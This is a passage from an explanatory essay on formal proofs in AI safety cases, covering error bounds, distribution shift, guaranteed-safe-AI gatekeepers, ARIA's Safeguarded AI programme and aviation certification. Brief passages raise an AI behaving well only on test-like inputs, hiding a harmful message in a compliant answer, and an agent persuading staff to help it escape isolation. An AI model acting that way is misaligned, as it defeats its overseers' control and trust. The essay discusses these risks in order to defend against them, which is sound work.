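AI systems may help develop heuristic estimates just as much. Christiano reports that they can increasingly automate ARC's technical work, and ARC is hiring an engineer to speed this up.

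## What a certificate can support in a safety argument

Before people rely on a system that could do serious harm, its developer may have to present a safety case, an organised argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. A certificate can be part of the evidence. But it proves an inequality about a mathematical function, and safety also depends on the world around that function. To get from the inequality to "this system is safe", the argument needs at least four more premises:

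1. The specification captures the harm that people want to prevent.
2. The certificate covers the inputs that the system will meet in use.
3. The bound is strong enough for the stakes.
4. The rest of the system behaves as the argument assumes.

A company that makes DNA to order might use a network to block orders for dangerous sequences, with a certificate proving that the network classifies at least 99% of orders correctly. The certificate can be true even if any of the four premises fails. The first fails if the company's definition of "dangerous" leaves out a pathogen. The second fails if criminals start sending orders unlike the usual ones, and the third fails if the misclassified orders include dangerous ones. The fourth fails if a technician can run the machine without sending the order through the network.

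### An average can hide a rare failure

Suppose the company receives a million orders a year, of which 100 are dangerous. A network that approves every order makes 100 mistakes, so it is 99.99% accurate. A certificate of 99% accuracy therefore can't rule out a network that blocks nothing.

In general, if the total error is at most ε and a class of inputs has probability p, then

error within the class ≤ ε / p

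because every mistake on the class also counts towards the total. Here ε/p is 0.01/0.0001 = 100, so the bound is vacuous. To guarantee that the network blocks at least 99% of the dangerous orders, the overall certificate would have to prove an accuracy of 99.9999%.

The company would do better with a separate certificate whose input distribution contains only dangerous orders. But someone would then have to describe those orders in advance, which is possible for known pathogens and much harder for ones nobody has designed yet.

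How strong the bound must be also depends on how often people use the system. If it makes a million decisions a day, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, we should expect about one disaster a day. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes basing AI safety on quantitative guarantees. It suggests that society could limit how many harmful events of a given size may happen per year. A limit of one disaster in a thousand years would allow this system a failure rate of about 3 in a trillion decisions. Establishing that by sampling would take about a trillion runs without a failure. A proof could establish it in principle, but would have to be far tighter than the cubic proof.

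### When the inputs change

Let P(x) be the probability of an input x under the distribution in the certificate, and Q(x) its probability in use. Let e(x) be 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 otherwise, and let w be the largest value of Q(x)/P(x), the largest factor by which any input has become more frequent. Then

error in use = Σ Q(x)·e(x) ≤ w · Σ P(x)·e(x) = w · (certified distribution's error)

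If the certified error is at most 1% and some inputs become fifty times as common, the guarantee falls to 50% accuracy. Accuracy drops that low only if the inputs the network gets wrong are the ones that became more common. The rule for rare classes is a special case, because looking only at a class with probability p makes each of its inputs 1/p times as frequent.

This inequality gives no guarantee if an input that had probability zero under P now occurs, because w is then infinite. An attacker can also send the same input every time. If P is uniform over N inputs, that input becomes N times as frequent, and the bound is informative only if the network makes no mistakes at all. A certificate with a separate bound for each region of inputs can give a stronger guarantee, because it limits where the errors can be.

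Nobody knows w in advance for a system that people use in the open. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely. If human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, the record no longer supports the same failure rate. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend assuming that inputs will change, partly because powerful AI systems will create new situations.

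A certificate that covers every input in a region helps guard against a network that behaves well only on inputs that look like a test, because recognising a test does not help the network pass. An average over test-like inputs does not give this protection.

### "Does no harm" has no formula over inputs and outputs

Suppose a driver asks a chatbot about a mountain road, and it answers, "The road is open." This is true on Monday, but by Tuesday snow has closed the road, and the same answer to the same question could get someone killed. A formula that contains only the question and the answer must give the same result on both days. Whether the answer is deceptive also depends on what information the chatbot had and why it gave that answer.

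Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications about outcomes in the world. They also consider requiring a chatbot never to give advice it "believes" is harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to read beliefs from the network. "Harm" also has unclear borderline cases. A measurable substitute may track harm well in ordinary situations but stop tracking it when a capable system optimises for the substitute. For example, a company trying to reduce complaints could make them harder to submit.

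Sometimes a safety specification is easier to write for the whole system than for the network inside it. No formula describes which photographs show a pedestrian, but engineers can use positions and speeds to specify that a car must not hit anyone. They then need a model of how the car and the people move.

Other requirements are hard to state even for software. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) criticises plans to base AI safety on proofs, and a reader's comment on it compares two requirements. A program can carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. It is much harder to specify that the program's ordinary messages never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server, because that would require describing everything on the internet that the messages could affect.

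Some researchers argue that such limits are fundamental. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) define a safe system exactly, as one that never makes a false claim. They define trust as the assumption that a system is safe, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that always matches or exceeds human ability. They prove that no system can satisfy all three definitions. These definitions are strict, so the result does not rule out systems that are almost always right or that match people on most tasks. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports a proof that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own output are NP-complete. As with ReLU networks, this result concerns the hardest cases, and particular checks may be easy.

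### The rest of the system

A proof about one part of a system can leave most of the risk of failure in place, as it did for the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to prove that bugs would not make the program fail. The proof did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would lower the chance of failure from about 50% to about 40%.

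Adding a second safeguard may help less than it seems. Suppose the DNA company uses two networks, each with a certificate that it misses at most one dangerous order in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same order at most once in a million. But networks trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so both could miss the same one in 1,000. Separate certificates don't rule this out. The company would need a certificate for the two networks together, or some other reason to believe their errors are independent.

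The certified network must also be the one that runs, and its rounding errors must stay within what the proof allows. People also have to act on its output, because blocking an order doesn't protect anyone if an employee routinely overrides the block.

### The case for building safety on proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling AGI. However intelligent a system is, it can't prove a false theorem, and a simple, trusted program can check its proofs. They propose that AI systems write software along with a proof that it meets its specification. Secure chips would run only software with such a proof, so a malicious user could not run a stolen model on them without one.

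They expect that the deployed programs would generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Neural networks would help discover algorithms, which AI tools would then turn into ordinary code. Their proposal therefore largely avoids the problem of certifying large networks.

Tegmark and Omohundro's main argument is that malicious AI systems will very likely find a way to exploit a system that has no proof of safety. Testing shows that the attacks people tried have failed, but a more capable attacker may find one that works. The lack of a proof doesn't show that a weakness exists, just as a failed check in the two-digit example didn't show a mistake. Still, for something like a nuclear weapons system, it would be reckless to assume that no attacker will find one.

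Dalrymple and colleagues leave more room for neural networks. The 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro as well as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They call their approach guaranteed safe AI, and it has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
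- A verifier produces a proof, or another quantitative guarantee, that the specification holds in the world model.

For an action a that an AI system proposes, the requirement might be

for every world model W in a plausible set, P(harm | a, W) ≤ δ

where δ is the acceptable risk. A program called a gatekeeper then lets the action through only if the verifier confirms the inequality. The proposed action works like the hints described earlier. It can come from a huge network that nobody understands or trusts, because the gatekeeper checks the action and not the weights. Loose bounds for large networks are then no obstacle, but everything depends on the world model and the specification.

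The world model doesn't have to predict exactly what people will do. It can contain a set of possible behaviors, and the verifier then has to show that the action is safe for all of them. (The aircraft benchmark that lists several ways a pilot may respond to advice works like this.) Errors in the model also have a simple effect on the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in the real world with probability at least

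(1 − ε)ⁿ

If errors are independent, proving an error rate of 0.1% per step guarantees only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. Raising that chance to 99% requires an error rate of about 0.001% per step.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give practical reasons. Testing has to start again for each new model, whereas developers could reuse a world model and a specification. Regulators and the public could read both and object to their assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for basing safety on theory as well as testing, but a weaker one for proof because, as Dickson points out, engineers treat the failure rates they get from structural models as estimates.

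### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson thinks that proofs work well for software but that nobody can build adequate world models for the most serious threats. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a system that would verify, for a given DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a conservative limit. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a person has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data about the body's initial state. A team at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map takes up 1.4 petabytes.

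Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, answered the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a sound model can be much simpler than an exact one. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could check that no pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells would let the virus in. This requires modeling only a tiny patch of cell membrane. The test would err on the safe side, since it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

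This is a relaxation like those that verifiers use for networks, and it has the same weakness of rejecting more harmless cases as the model gets simpler. It also covers only infection by a virus, so it would not detect a harmful sequence inserted directly into a cell's DNA, a possibility Dickson mentions.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro proposes a simpler scheme in which a biosafety board would list safe sequences and the machine would provably make nothing else. "The sequence is on the list" is an exact specification, and checking it requires no biology. But the proof no longer establishes that the DNA is harmless, because the board now makes that judgment. The original paper went further and proposed design software that would produce only designs provably safe for humans.

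Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a general version of this objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that adding a world model moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an even older objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worried that a revision of physics could make a proof irrelevant. This seems the least of the difficulties, since current physics is extremely accurate in everyday conditions and models of cells and people are not.

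Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage when people can examine the model and compare it with observations, but stating the assumptions explicitly doesn't make them more likely to be true.

### How strong is the promised guarantee?

Dickson understood proponents to promise a 0% failure rate. Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme described below, replied that the specification may include probabilities of harm, so the approach does not depend on eliminating every failure. He is right that the paper's definition allows a proven upper limit on risk. But the definition also allows an estimate that is certain to become valid only as computation grows without limit. Such an estimate could still be too low when people have to make a decision, as Ammann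 acknowledges, so calling the system "guaranteed safe" overstates what the estimate establishes.

Hatfield-Dodds says that even a model with a few billion weights is far too big for verification tools. Ammann largely accepts this, but replies that the guarantees concern the world model, not the weights of large AI systems. She thinks the approach suits fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but is a poor fit for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety.

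In a comment on her reply, Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates of the approach point to closed, well-understood fields to argue that it is feasible, but to the dangers of frontier AI to argue that it is important. He calls the proposals "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. His complaint is fair about language models. But verified infrastructure could still limit the damage that a dangerous AI system or its users could do, even if no one has proved anything about the system itself.

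### Proving something narrower

A simple backup controller that can take over from the AI system reduces how much has to be proved. The verifier then has to show only that the backup can still bring the machine to safety after the next few steps. Ammann describes this design, which engineers call a black-box simplex architecture.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 · 5) = 40 metres to stop. An AI system makes a driving decision every 0.1 seconds, and at constant speed the car covers 2 metres in that time. Before each decision, a monitor checks whether the car could still stop if the AI system kept control for two more steps:

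| Distance to obstacle | Distance after two steps | Who drives next? |
|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 41 m | AI system |
| 43 m | 39 m | backup |

At 43 metres the backup takes over, with 3 metres to spare. A real monitor would also allow for the AI system speeding up. This argument doesn't depend on the AI system's weights, so the system can be any size. But it holds only if the brakes work as stated. On ice, with half the braking force, the car would need 80 metres to stop.

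For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend also monitoring the system during use to check whether observations still fit the world model. The guarantee has the form "if the road is dry, the car can stop", and the monitor checks whether the road is dry. Hatfield-Dodds likes this idea but has commented that it would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. That would be true only if the proof needed no assumptions about the world.

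An AI system could also hide a harmful message in an answer that meets the specification. Ammann suggests asking for a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then either give that answer or refuse, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. This works for tasks with exactly one right answer. It would exclude most writing and design, unless people accept a weaker limit on the information its choice can carry.

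### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) supports this approach with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA started the programme in mid-2024 to show that frontier AI could control valuable physical systems with quantitative guarantees. It also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should act on the world only through gatekeepers. Nine teams were to develop methods for particular applications, according to the University of Oxford's announcement, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

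The programme has since changed direction twice. In November 2025 it cancelled a plan to fund a specialised machine-learning team. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for the team went to tools that help AI agents write and check formal proofs.

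The programme later dropped a planned second call for projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its priority. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page attributes the change to progress in AI, which disproved the original plan's assumption that dangerous models might not become openly available. That plan was to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than giving people direct access to a general-purpose chatbot. Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

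Eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million to produce proofs for software and hardware that people already use, including code on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents. There is good evidence that such proofs can work. An earlier programme by the US defence research agency DARPA put verified software on a manned helicopter and other systems, and the software withstood sustained attacks by security testers. The difficulty was the human labour that proofs required, which AI systems can increasingly do.

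These projects mostly prove properties of ordinary code. Ammann's thesis still includes, as a later goal, networks that control physical systems, with certificates such as Lyapunov functions. The programme ends in late 2027, so it may still produce the demonstration that Hatfield-Dodds asked for, though that demonstration will more likely concern a firewall or an operating system than the behavior of a frontier model.

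The changes also bear on Dickson's prediction that AI would help prove theorems, but would not help model the world and write specifications until it was too late to matter. The first part has held up very well, since AI systems now write long formal proofs. On the second part, Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, what people still have to trust will increasingly be the specifications and assumptions. The programme is therefore developing ways for AI systems to suggest counterexamples and hidden assumptions, while people decide what the specification should be.

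### Aviation as a test case

Aviation is one field where a regulator has examined how proofs about a neural network could count as evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace did this in a joint project called ForMuLA, which reported in 2023. They examined what formal methods (mathematical proofs and the tools that find them) could add to "learning assurance", the part of EASA's AI framework that deals with how developers build and check trained components. They proposed formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for several certification objectives, meaning that a manufacturer could offer a proof as evidence of having met one of them.

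The project's example was estimating how much longer a mechanical component will last, the task in the Collins benchmark described earlier. A proof can show that sensor errors up to a stated size won't move the estimate out of an acceptable range, but it can't show that the estimate is right. A network that always answered "500 hours" would be perfectly robust even when it was wrong, so the manufacturer still needs test data from real components.

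The four premises are easier to defend here than for a chatbot:

- Engineers can state the required behavior in numbers.
- The sensors have known ranges, and the manufacturer has to define the conditions in which the network will operate.
- Maintenance staff can inspect the component if an estimate looks wrong.

Someone still has to show that the certified region matches those operating conditions and that the stated sensor errors are realistic. ForMuLA was a research project, so its results are a proposal for how to use certificates, not product approval. Ladner and colleagues consider guarantees essential for certification in safety-critical fields, but also call neural network verification an open problem.

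### Frontier models and their regulators

No frontier AI developer is known to have based a safety case on a certificate for its model, and no regulator is known to require one. They could hardly do so at present, because nobody has strictly proved an informative bound for a whole pretrained language model. Developers rely mainly on tests and on red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. As an example of how much these methods can miss, Dalrymple and colleagues note that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had tested it in detail for months.

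Even with a strong proof, a regulator would need to know that it applied to the system in use. Dickson notes that someone using a chatbot over the internet can't tell which model is answering. Ammann suggests linking the proof to the system with cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware, but still treats this as an open problem in her programme thesis. She also asks there who should decide how much risk a specification may allow, which we can't settle with a proof.

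A frontier developer's safety case could include proofs about the software around the model sooner than proofs about the model itself. Suppose the developer argues that an AI agent can't send data out of its test environment, whatever it does. A proof that the isolation software blocks every unauthorised connection would support this claim directly and hold for any model. ARIA (2026) describes the aim of such proofs as confining a system's behavior to its specification. The developer would still have to show that the hardware has no other route out and that the agent can't persuade an employee to open one.
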